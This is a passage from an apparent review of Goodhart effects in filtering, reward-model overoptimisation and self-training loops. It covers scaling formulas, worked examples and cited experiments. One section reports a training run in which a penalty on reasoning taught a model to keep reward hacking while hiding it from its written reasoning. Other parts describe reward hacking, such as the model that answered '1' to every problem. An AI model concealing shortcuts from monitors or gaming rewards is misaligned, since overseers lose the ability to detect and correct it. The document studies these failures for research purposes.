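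Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training won't necessarily find such a model, even though one exists. Limiting the score also rules out this form of the problem, and a pass-or-fail filter's scores are already limited. But capping scores can cause other problems when the real stakes have no such limit. For example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

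Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. In the clearest test, Starling 7B, the larger reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would overrate and found some, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require over 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, so a worse case may exist.

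If the errors of reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain why quality falls when developers optimise against them. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The filter scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but for middling outputs, whose quality is within 1 of the average, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The filter is right on average at every level of quality. Yet the outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, and those that score above 3 only about 0.34, because 97% of the outputs above 3 are middling ones with large positive errors. A developer who raised the threshold from 1 to 3 would discard most of the very good outputs.

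### Curves for reward models

Measuring where quality peaks takes many human judgements at every level of selection. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

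The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept going up. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, and R the gain in the gold score. Picking the best of n answers gave

R(d) = d · (α − β · d),

and reinforcement learning gave

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the filter's errors offset that improvement. Both depend on the proxy model and the optimisation method.

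For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β · log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1),

with a gain of β times that distance. The gain is back to zero at e, or about 2.7, times the distance of the peak.

For example, for best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 4 nats corresponds to about 148 candidates.

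| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is quite flat near its peak, so a developer who stops well short of the peak loses little. With these numbers, best-of-16 achieves 90% of the possible gain with about a ninth of the compute. Going past the peak also reduces the gain slowly here, and the gain doesn't return to zero until about 24 million candidates.

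Reinforcement learning can reach such distances without drawing millions of samples, and the distance at which true quality peaks is very sensitive to the quality of the filter. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at about 7.4 nats. If a better filter lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to about 20 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

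Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could bear more selection. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. The size of the model under optimisation seemed to matter less, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it began with better answers, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

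Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

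They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since normally distributed regressional errors can't cause one. They saw no adversarial effects, which they thought their models were too weak to produce, and they caution that the curves may not hold for more capable models.

A further limitation is that Gao and colleagues used a model, the gold model, as the true judge. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 candidates, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Their curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so they leave out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

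Preference training has a similar limit even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO and two related methods on a fixed set of human preferences. As they allowed more divergence, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones rose and then fell. Many runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

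The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest showed little or no decline with one of the methods. Accuracy at picking the preferred summary of a pair didn't predict which models would write good summaries. This is a problem for developers, who often use this accuracy to evaluate filters.

### How many comparisons a given amount of selection needs

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, K the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ the standard deviation of true quality and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If quality is normally distributed and independent from one response to another, then

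gain in quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two quantities in the brackets are separate limits. Moving a model by K nats can't raise its average quality by more than σ√(2K), however good the filter is. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data gives the filter no information about any others. At best, the filter can pick the best of the relevant responses, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average.

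Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow in line with log(pM). Allowing less wastes information, and allowing more risks optimising against the filter's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence. For best-of-n, whose divergence is close to log n − 1, that means ten times as many candidates. The gain they can guarantee is a little lower, because it depends on log(p√(2M)). By that more cautious measure, ten times as many comparisons would justify only about three times as many candidates.

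Quality improves very slowly with more data. If every response were relevant to every prompt, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling on quality by 37%.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge of true quality and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which true quality peaked. With the smallest proxy, the height of the peak followed √(log M) almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), while √M and M fitted much worse (0.803 and 0.571). Log M fitted nearly as well as √(log M), at 0.990, and only the results from the larger proxies distinguished the two. The pattern still held, slightly less closely, when a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

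These fits support the predicted height of the peak more than the advice on where to stop, because they don't test whether the best divergence grows like log(pM). The theory also puts a ceiling on quality but doesn't explain why quality declines. In its model, optimising against an ideal proxy that uses the comparisons correctly never lowers quality, however hard the developer optimises, so the fall in real systems must come from flaws that the theory leaves out. The smallest data set covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, so variety grew along with quantity. The experiments also selected or reweighted finished answers without training the model on them.

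Despite these gaps, the formula offers a useful default for reward models, which is to increase selection only when the filter's training data has grown by a large factor. The formula is harder to apply to a language model that judges without any comparison data, because there is no obvious value for M.

### Stricter filtering of web text

Too much selection can do harm even when the model didn't write the text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, examined a common way to clean web text before training a language model on it. A simple classifier learned to tell raw web pages from pages in OpenWebText2, which served as the example of good text. The more a page resembled those in OpenWebText2, the more likely the filter was to keep it.

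Gao made six training sets with increasingly strict filter settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages. Each set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering didn't reduce the amount of training data. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and evaluated it on 13 tests of language and knowledge. Average accuracy first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every test, the model trained on the most heavily filtered text scored lower than at least one other model, although several tests were too noisy to show a trend.

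Gao suggested regressional Goodhart as the cause. But independent normal errors can't make quality fall, and Gao's follow-up experiment points to a systematic error, in which the filter removed good text because it was unlike OpenWebText2. A second classifier estimated how much of each training set resembled books. This share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of the pages, then dropped sharply. The share that resembled medical abstracts fell even earlier.

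The quality of a training set also depends on how its documents complement one another, which no score for a single document can capture. A thousand excellent news articles may make a worse training set than a mixture that includes some mediocre medical writing. In self-training, a strict filter can also narrow the range of outputs, even if it never accepts a bad one. The best threshold differed from test to test, and Gao didn't expect the exact figures to carry over to other filters. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was stricter than any Gao tested and discarded about 98.7% of its web text, but this experiment can't show whether that was too strict.

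### A penalty on written reasoning

Selection can also hide the evidence a developer would use to notice a problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

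If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, by the end the model was taking about four times as many shortcuts it didn't mention, while the number it mentioned had fallen by only about a tenth. Anyone tracking only the wording would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Training favours the second option because only that one keeps the reward the shortcuts earn. This is a causal failure under Goodhart's law, because the penalty acted on a symptom of the shortcuts rather than their cause. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation.

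## Whether filter errors grow or shrink over generations

A filter that makes a mistake once will usually make it again, and each generation of the model trains on the previous generation's outputs that passed the filter. A rare error could become common even if the filter never changes. It could also disappear, because the filter still removes most bad outputs in each generation. The outcome depends mainly on whether the filter scores any kind of wrong answer higher than the right ones.

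### The amplification law

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what repeated filtering does to a model when the filter stays fixed. In each generation, the model produces K candidates and the filter keeps one at random, with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the score of output x. Higher-scoring outputs are therefore more likely to be kept. The next model learns the distribution of the kept outputs perfectly. The paper's motivating example is people choosing one of four pictures from an image generator, but the same mathematics applies to an automatic filter.

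In one generation, the share of output x grows by a factor of

average of K · e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals).

With many candidates, the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r over the model's outputs, so K cancels and

next share of x = current share of x · e^r(x) / average of e^r.

The average is the same for every output, so dividing by it only makes the shares add up to 1. After t generations,

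share of x ∝ starting share of x · e^(t · r(x)).

Ferbach and colleagues point out that t generations of filtering and retraining have the same ideal result as reinforcement learning on the same score with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. Many generations of mild filtering therefore have the same effect as one generation of harsh filtering, and doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the number of generations.

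They prove that the average score keeps rising. If r* is the highest score the starting model can reach, then

next average of e^r ≥ current average of e^r + ((K − 1)/K) · variance of e^r / e^(r*).

The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance in scores, so the score rises fastest while the outputs still differ a lot in score. As low-scoring outputs disappear, the variance shrinks to zero and the model converges to the highest-scoring outputs, which keep the same proportions relative to one another that they had at the start.

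These results do not take true quality into account. The loop ends with an excellent model if the highest-scoring outputs are the best ones, but if they are persuasive errors, the final model produces only those errors, even if they were rare at first.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a generator of small pictures of ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, it made 50,000 pictures and trained on the 2,500 that the filter kept. When the score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed a plane, planes came to dominate the output. When the score was the classifier's confidence in its top label, whatever the object, the mix of objects also became steadily less even, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. A person inspecting one picture at a time would not have identified this bias as an error.

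### A worked example

Suppose a model starts with 60% correct answers, which score 1, and 35% plain errors, which score 0. The other 5% are persuasive errors, which score 1.3. That is a small advantage. With one correct answer and one persuasive error to choose from, the filter picks the error 57% of the time. The amplification law then gives:

| Generation | Correct answers | Persuasive errors | Plain errors | Mean filter score |
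|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 75% | 8% | 16% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 81% | 12% | 6% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 81% | 17% | 2% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 37% | 63% | almost 0% | 1.19 |

The ratio of persuasive errors to correct answers grows by 35% (a factor of e^0.3) in every generation, including the first two, when accuracy improves by 21 points. Accuracy improves at first because correct answers replace plain errors faster than persuasive errors replace correct answers. Once the plain errors are nearly gone, correct answers score below average, so their share starts to fall.

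The drop in accuracy is hard to detect from the mean score. Between generations 5 and 10, the score rises by about 0.02 per generation, as if training had nearly converged, while accuracy falls by about 7 points per generation. The KL divergence from the starting model is also a poor signal of the drop, since it is only 1.4 nats by generation 10, less than the 1.84 nats for picking the best of 16 samples once.

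Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied loops in which some of the people choosing outputs are malicious. They show that the effect of the bad choices on true quality depends on the covariance between true quality and the score behind those choices. In the example, the law gives this exactly:

change in accuracy = covariance of correctness and e^r / average of e^r.

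The covariance is calculated over the model's current outputs, so its sign can change even though the filter stays the same. Here the correlation between correctness and score falls from 0.83 at the start to −0.88 by generation 5. A developer who validated the filter only before training would have had good reason to trust it.

Persuasive errors overtake correct answers after about eight generations. Making them ten times rarer at the start, at 0.5% instead of 5%, would delay this to about 16 generations. A small reduction in how much the filter overrates them, halving their advantage so that they scored 1.15, would delay it by about as much.

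How fast errors grow also depends on how the filter selects answers. With two candidates, the ratio of persuasive errors to correct answers grows by about 12% in the first generation instead of 35%. But if the filter always keeps the highest-scoring of 16 candidates, persuasive errors make up 56% of the training data after one generation, because that is the chance that at least one of the 16 is a persuasive error.

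The law assumes a perfect learner with unlimited data and treats each kind of output separately. Real models generalise, so a persuasive style that succeeds on one question can spread to others, and errors may grow faster than the law predicts. A model may also learn something from its correct answers that helps it on new questions. The rise and fall of accuracy still matches the human ratings that Gulcehre and colleagues collected for translations. Many self-training experiments run for only two to five rounds, and in the example a loop that stopped after three rounds would look like a clear success.

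### When errors stay level or die out

With a pass-or-fail filter, a wrong answer that passes gets the same score as a right one. If the filter always passes or always fails a given output, the ratio of right to wrong answers among those that pass never changes. The original filter in the first worked example, which passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, would raise accuracy from 60% to 82% over the generations and then hold it there.

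The false-positive rate would still climb from 30% to 100%, because the only wrong answers left would be ones that pass the filter. But wrong answers would fall from 40% of outputs to 18%, so a rising false-positive rate does not by itself show that errors are growing.

This may explain why Zhang found so little drift with leaky unit tests. A program with a bug that the tests miss earns the same reward as a correct program. Zhang repeated the experiment with two more model families. The rate of wrong passes stayed flat in two of the three families and declined in the third. It also did not grow when training continued to twice the original length.

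*Rate or Fate?* predicts that if a filter's mistakes are random and independent on each attempt, wrong answers eventually disappear as long as its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate, however noisy the filter is. In an experiment with artificially corrupted rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs switched from learning to unlearning at the point where the two rates were equal, as predicted.

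The analysis also gives how fast the last wrong answers disappear. If the filter never rejects right answers, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the filter sometimes rejects right answers, that share shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Rejecting right answers does more damage at this stage because nearly all the answers are right.

Real filters rarely make mistakes this evenly. In the example with persuasive errors, wrong answers initially scored only 0.16 on average, compared with 1 for right answers, yet the persuasive errors still came to outnumber the right answers. This happened because they scored higher than the right answers, even though the average across all wrong answers was low.

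The result in *Rate or Fate?* also assumes that the tasks stay the same. Pu and colleagues trained a model on practice programs it wrote itself, with a gate to keep out the bad ones. As long as the gate rejected any bad programs, the true-positive rate stayed above the false-positive rate. Yet accuracy collapsed on problems like those in training when 40% of the bad programs got through, and across all their tests when 70% did. They attribute the collapse to feedback, in which each bad program that entered the pool made the model more likely to write others like it.

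### Mixing in reference data

The simplest way to slow amplification is to dilute the filtered outputs with data that the filter didn't choose. This reference data can be real data or a stock of outputs from the starting model. If a fraction η of each generation's training data is filtered and the rest is reference data, then

next share of x = (1 − η) · reference share of x + η · filtered share of x.

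Ferbach and colleagues prove two things about this mixture when the loop starts from the reference distribution. The average of e^r stays above its starting value, so the filter still has an effect. And if η is less than 1/K, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data. With four candidates and one-seventh of the data filtered, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats. Their picture experiment used two-thirds real data and one-third filtered pictures. The average score rose and then levelled off, and the mix of objects stayed roughly even.

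The guarantee is demanding because one-seventh is very little filtered data. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive a formula for where the mixture settles when the number of candidates is large and the filter is fixed:

final share of x = (1 − η) · reference share of x · Z / (Z − η · e^r(x)),

where Z is the average of e^r in the final model, which has to take the value that makes the shares add up to 1. Applied to the worked example, with unfiltered outputs of the starting model as the reference data, the formula gives these long-run results:

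| Reference data in each generation | Correct answers | Persuasive errors | Plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 72% | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| 50% | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| 100% | 60% | 5% | 35% |

Mixing in 10% reference data prevents the complete takeover but leaves the model far worse than it was at the start. With 30%, the loop finishes about as accurate as it started. A 50% mixture is close to the best for this filter, but its accuracy of 68% is well below the 81% that the unmixed loop reached in generation 2. Developers therefore do better without reference data if they can measure accuracy and stop at the right time, but including it is safer if they can't.

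Wei and Zhang similarly conclude from their theory that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. The theory guarantees that a loop with real data beats the real data itself, but this guarantee fails when the bad choices are negatively correlated with true quality.

Reference data works much better if it is more accurate than the model. If it consisted entirely of correct answers from outside the loop, the share of persuasive errors would be multiplied by about 1.35η each generation once most of the model's answers were correct. The errors would then die out whenever η was below 74%. A mix with about a quarter outside data would therefore be enough to reverse their growth, while any amount of the model's own unfiltered output only limits that growth.

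### Shifting preferences

People's tastes can also move towards what a model shows them. Wei and colleagues add this to the loop by representing people's preferences as a direction in a space of features, such as tone or topic. After each generation, this direction shifts slightly towards the average of the model's outputs. Without reference data, any output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely and people's preferences end up matching it, so which output takes over depends on the starting point.

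The experiment ran for 20 rounds on the same kind of picture generator, with a classifier in place of people. The share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the initial preference was for planes, and cats came to dominate when it was for cats. When 90% of the pictures in each round were real, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point. But with selection as sharp as in the experiments, their proof requires filtered data to make up less than one part in ten billion of the data. The experiments succeeded far outside that limit, so they are better evidence than the theorem of how much reference data a real loop needs.

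Choosing the reference data carefully also helped. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of picture to keep at least an 8% share of the output. Real pictures weighted towards those four kinds achieved this when they made up a third of the training data, while an even mix failed even at half.

### Several filters and several models

Reference data may not be the only way to prevent a takeover. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) switch randomly between two filters, using the first a fraction q of the time. If each filter gives low scores to the outputs that the other scores highest, the model ends up producing both kinds in proportions close to q and 1 − q, even without real data. They interpret this result as a fair compromise between two groups of people with different values.

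Alternating between two faulty filters can cancel mild, unrelated biases but not strong ones. Suppose two filters are used equally often and both give correct answers a score of 1, but each overrates a different kind of error. If each filter scores the error it overrates at 1.3 and the other error at 0, then in a mostly correct model each error's share changes by an average factor of (e^0.3 + e^−1)/2, or 0.86, per generation, and both kinds of error die out. If the filters score the errors they overrate at 3 instead, the factor is 3.9, and the model's output ends up split equally between the two kinds of error. Alternating filters does nothing about errors that both overrate, which were common among the judges Zhou tested.

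Models can also affect one another, since one model's outputs often end up in another's training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unfiltered outputs and outputs that people selected, including outputs of the other model. With enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. They then examined how that state changes when the developer of one model uses slightly more selected data. For a single model, this reliably improves its score. With two models, the change also affects the other model, whose outputs feed back into the first and can push it in a different direction.

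In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a captioning model and an image model learn from each other. More selected captions would raise the captioning model's score by one unit if it trained alone, but would lower it by half a unit after the feedback between the models. This result is less worrying because the models influence each other so strongly that repeated training would never settle at the state in question. A simulation with 24-dimensional data is more convincing. More selection for the first model improved both models when they influenced each other weakly, but when the influence was strong, it improved the first and made the second worse. The study treats people's preferences as the standard of quality, so the selection itself was free of errors, and the second model still got worse.

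### Fresh labels in every round

As an error becomes more common, it also becomes easier to find. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains about 50 persuasive errors at the start and 166 by generation 3. If people label a later sample and the developer retrains the filter on it, the training data will include more examples of the mistake that most needs correcting. If retraining lowered the score of persuasive errors from 1.3 to 0.7, their ratio to correct answers would shrink by 26% per generation instead of growing by 35%.

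Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. In each round, the developer collects new preferences about the latest model's answers and trains a new reward model before training the language model further.

Wolf and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the 7-billion-parameter model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They ran nearly every version of the experiment eight times and measured the results on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

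The gap between the reward model's scores and true quality narrowed with each round. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it no longer did. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds. After four rounds, every method the researchers tried still left a small amount of overoptimisation, in which the score rises while true quality doesn't.

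The best results came from training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far. At least part of the benefit must come from labelling the model's current outputs, not just from having more data, because reward models trained on only the latest preferences also did much better than a single round, with no more data than the first one had. Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging their scores or their parameters, did not clearly improve on using the latest one alone, although some combinations nearly matched the best method when the reward models were larger.

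Results depended heavily on which language model each round started from. Returning to the original fine-tuned model every time and training it against the newest reward model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest language model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward models had new labels. Starting from a blend of earlier and later models led to steady improvement on average but couldn't fix the worst runs.

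The amplification law may explain why. A better filter changes the rate at which errors grow or shrink later, but it doesn't undo earlier growth. In the worked example, a model at generation 10 starts the next round with 63% persuasive errors, and a reset returns it to 5%. Correct outputs that have become extremely rare are also slow to return, because the filter can only select from what the model still produces. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to this loss of variety. However, a reset also discards whatever the model learned in earlier rounds, and they think blending might overtake resetting after more rounds.

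These results come from small models and a simulated judge with fixed preferences and no fatigue. The average gap also hides a remaining weakness. Wolf and colleagues found that, in every round, the full distributions of the two scores moved apart again as the language model moved far from its starting point. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, they conclude that feedback on a model's own outputs can reinforce the reward model's blind spots.

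### Training without a filter

Model collapse is a different problem that occurs without a filter. When a model trains on unselected samples of its own text, no kind of output has an advantage, so the amplification law predicts no change. The small copying losses that Zenil and colleagues describe still accumulate, but in no particular direction, whereas a filter's errors push every generation the same way.

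*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two open models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued its pretraining on them. The average score on six standard tests fell slowly but consistently, from 59.9 to 58.4–59.0 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.1–63.6 for the larger one, depending on how much real text the model received as a prompt. The text seemed to get worse faster. When GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted text with real pretraining text, it chose the model's text 11% of the time in the first round and 1% in the third.

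They also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. They had the 7-billion-parameter model generate three times as much text as they needed, sorted the text into thirds by the model's own perplexity, and trained on one third at a time.

| Training text | Average test score | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
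| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Least surprising third | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle third | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| Most surprising third | 59.5 | 11.40 |

The first two filters seem to have prevented most of the small loss in test scores. But none of the three improved on the original model, and all of them left it slightly worse at predicting real text than unfiltered training did. Differences this small could be noise. Each filter ran for only one round, so the experiment can't show whether its errors would have grown. The result suggests that a model's confidence is a weak guide to which general text is worth learning from, even though it helped Huang and colleagues on questions with definite answers.

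Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains from successful self-training come from the knowledge people build into the process through careful prompts and filters. Their control runs only partly support this. Training on the same amount of real text improved the smaller model's average score but not the larger one's.

### Updates that raise the score and lower true quality

In the worked example, quality falls because the filter overrates some wrong answers. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter can lower quality without ever accepting a wrong answer. In their setup, a system proposes changes to itself, and a gate accepts a change only if the new version scores higher on a set of tasks. The score is the number of tasks the system solves within a fixed time per task, and true quality is the number it solves with no time limit.

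For example, a model's starting version might solve all ten of its tasks but wait until just after the time limit to give each answer, so the gate scores it 0. After the first update, the model answers the first task correctly and immediately but gets the last task wrong. Its score rises to 1. The new error doesn't lower the score, because the old version's correct answer to the last task came too late to count. Each later update makes the same two changes to the next pair of tasks, working inward from both ends of the list.

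| Updates accepted | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Gate's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In general, with n tasks, the version after i updates has i fast successes and n − 2i slow ones. The gate's score is i and true quality is n − i, so each update raises the gate's score by 1 and lowers true quality by 1. After n/2 updates, no slow successes remain.

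The gate accepts exactly the updates that raise the score, and every success it counts is genuine. Nobody is trying to game it. Its only errors are false negatives, because it misses slow successes, so a developer who checked the accepted answers would find no errors.

The gap between the score and true quality closes from −10 to 0, so by the end the score is perfectly accurate, but the system is half as good as it was. Developers therefore can't tell what is happening from proxy drift alone and have to compare the true quality of successive versions directly. The exchange also need not be one for one, since the gate would accept a single update that gained one fast success and lost all nine of the remaining slow ones.

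The construction proves that such a sequence of updates exists, not that ordinary training would produce one. Training is unlikely to start with a system that solves every problem slightly too late. But developers often limit the time or length of an answer to save computation, and a milder form of the same tradeoff seems quite plausible, where a model stops solving hard problems but answers easy ones faster.

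Moser and colleagues note that a longer time limit exposes the loss immediately. They recommend keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating the system with a longer one. That works if the updates don't depend on when the longer tests happen. They write that it is an open question how much quality a system could lose between those tests if it adapted to their schedule.

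## What happens when the filter changes along with the model

Most of the filters discussed so far stayed fixed while the model changed, but in many self-training loops the filter changes too. Each round of training changes the grader when a model grades its own answers, and a majority vote over the model's latest answers changes as those answers do.

If a model filters its own training data, a better model may also judge better, which improves the data for the next model. Yuan and colleagues hoped for this in self-rewarding models. But when a model is confidently wrong, its mistakes pass the filter, and training on them makes it even more confident. Both can happen in the same run, on different questions.

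### Majority voting

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote as the reward for reinforcement learning. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. For each problem, solutions with the most common final answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. After one update, the model wrote solutions to new problems, which were scored by a new vote.

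They trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested on three separate competitions. With each training set, accuracy peaked at roughly double the untrained model's. On two of the sets, training with the vote worked about as well as training with known answers. On the third, a hard collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose just as fast at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. Training with known answers kept improving the model. After 1,200 steps, the model trained with the vote answered every problem with "1" and a few meaningless words.

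That answer earns the maximum reward because the reward measures only agreement:

average reward = share of solutions that give the most common answer.

If all 32 solutions give the answer "1", then "1" is the majority answer and all 32 get full marks, as they would if the model had solved every problem correctly. But solving the problems takes different reasoning for each one, while a single habit is enough to answer "1" every time. Once the model has that habit, all its rewards are identical, so only a weak KL penalty pushes it back. Its accuracy is then the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

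Shafayat and colleagues also tried labelling every problem once, by a majority vote of the untrained model, and keeping those labels throughout training. Although many of the labels must have been wrong, training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the best achieved with a recomputed vote. With fixed labels, a model that answers "1" to every problem is rewarded only where the label is 1. Recomputing the vote therefore seems to have caused the collapse, and it brought no clear benefit in this experiment.

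Training only on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented the collapse, at least for three passes through the data. Developers can pick out that third without known answers by keeping the problems on which the untrained model's answers agree most often. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. The collapse could also be detected without known answers, because the reward jumped suddenly and the KL divergence rose sharply. In the earlier worked example, persuasive errors took over slowly and would have given no such warning.

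### Rewards that come from the model's own confidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of training more generally in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They divide the rewards a model derives from itself into two classes. Ensemble-based rewards measure agreement among several answers, as majority voting does. Some variants also vote across rephrased versions of the question or group answers by meaning. Certainty-based rewards use the probabilities the model assigns to its own text, such as the probability of the whole response or how strongly it favours particular next words.

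Their main theorem concerns majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a question, and β the strength of the KL penalty. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new probability would be

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Real updates move the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. As long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes some progress, p approaches 1. He and colleagues extend the argument to the certainty-based rewards, which also sharpen the model's initial distribution.

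Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With β = 1, each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7:

| Round | Average reward | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% | 1% |

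The reward is the same in both cases. Over many questions with this split, average accuracy rises if the majority is right on more than half of them. If it is right on 70%, accuracy rises from 54% to 70% and stops there.

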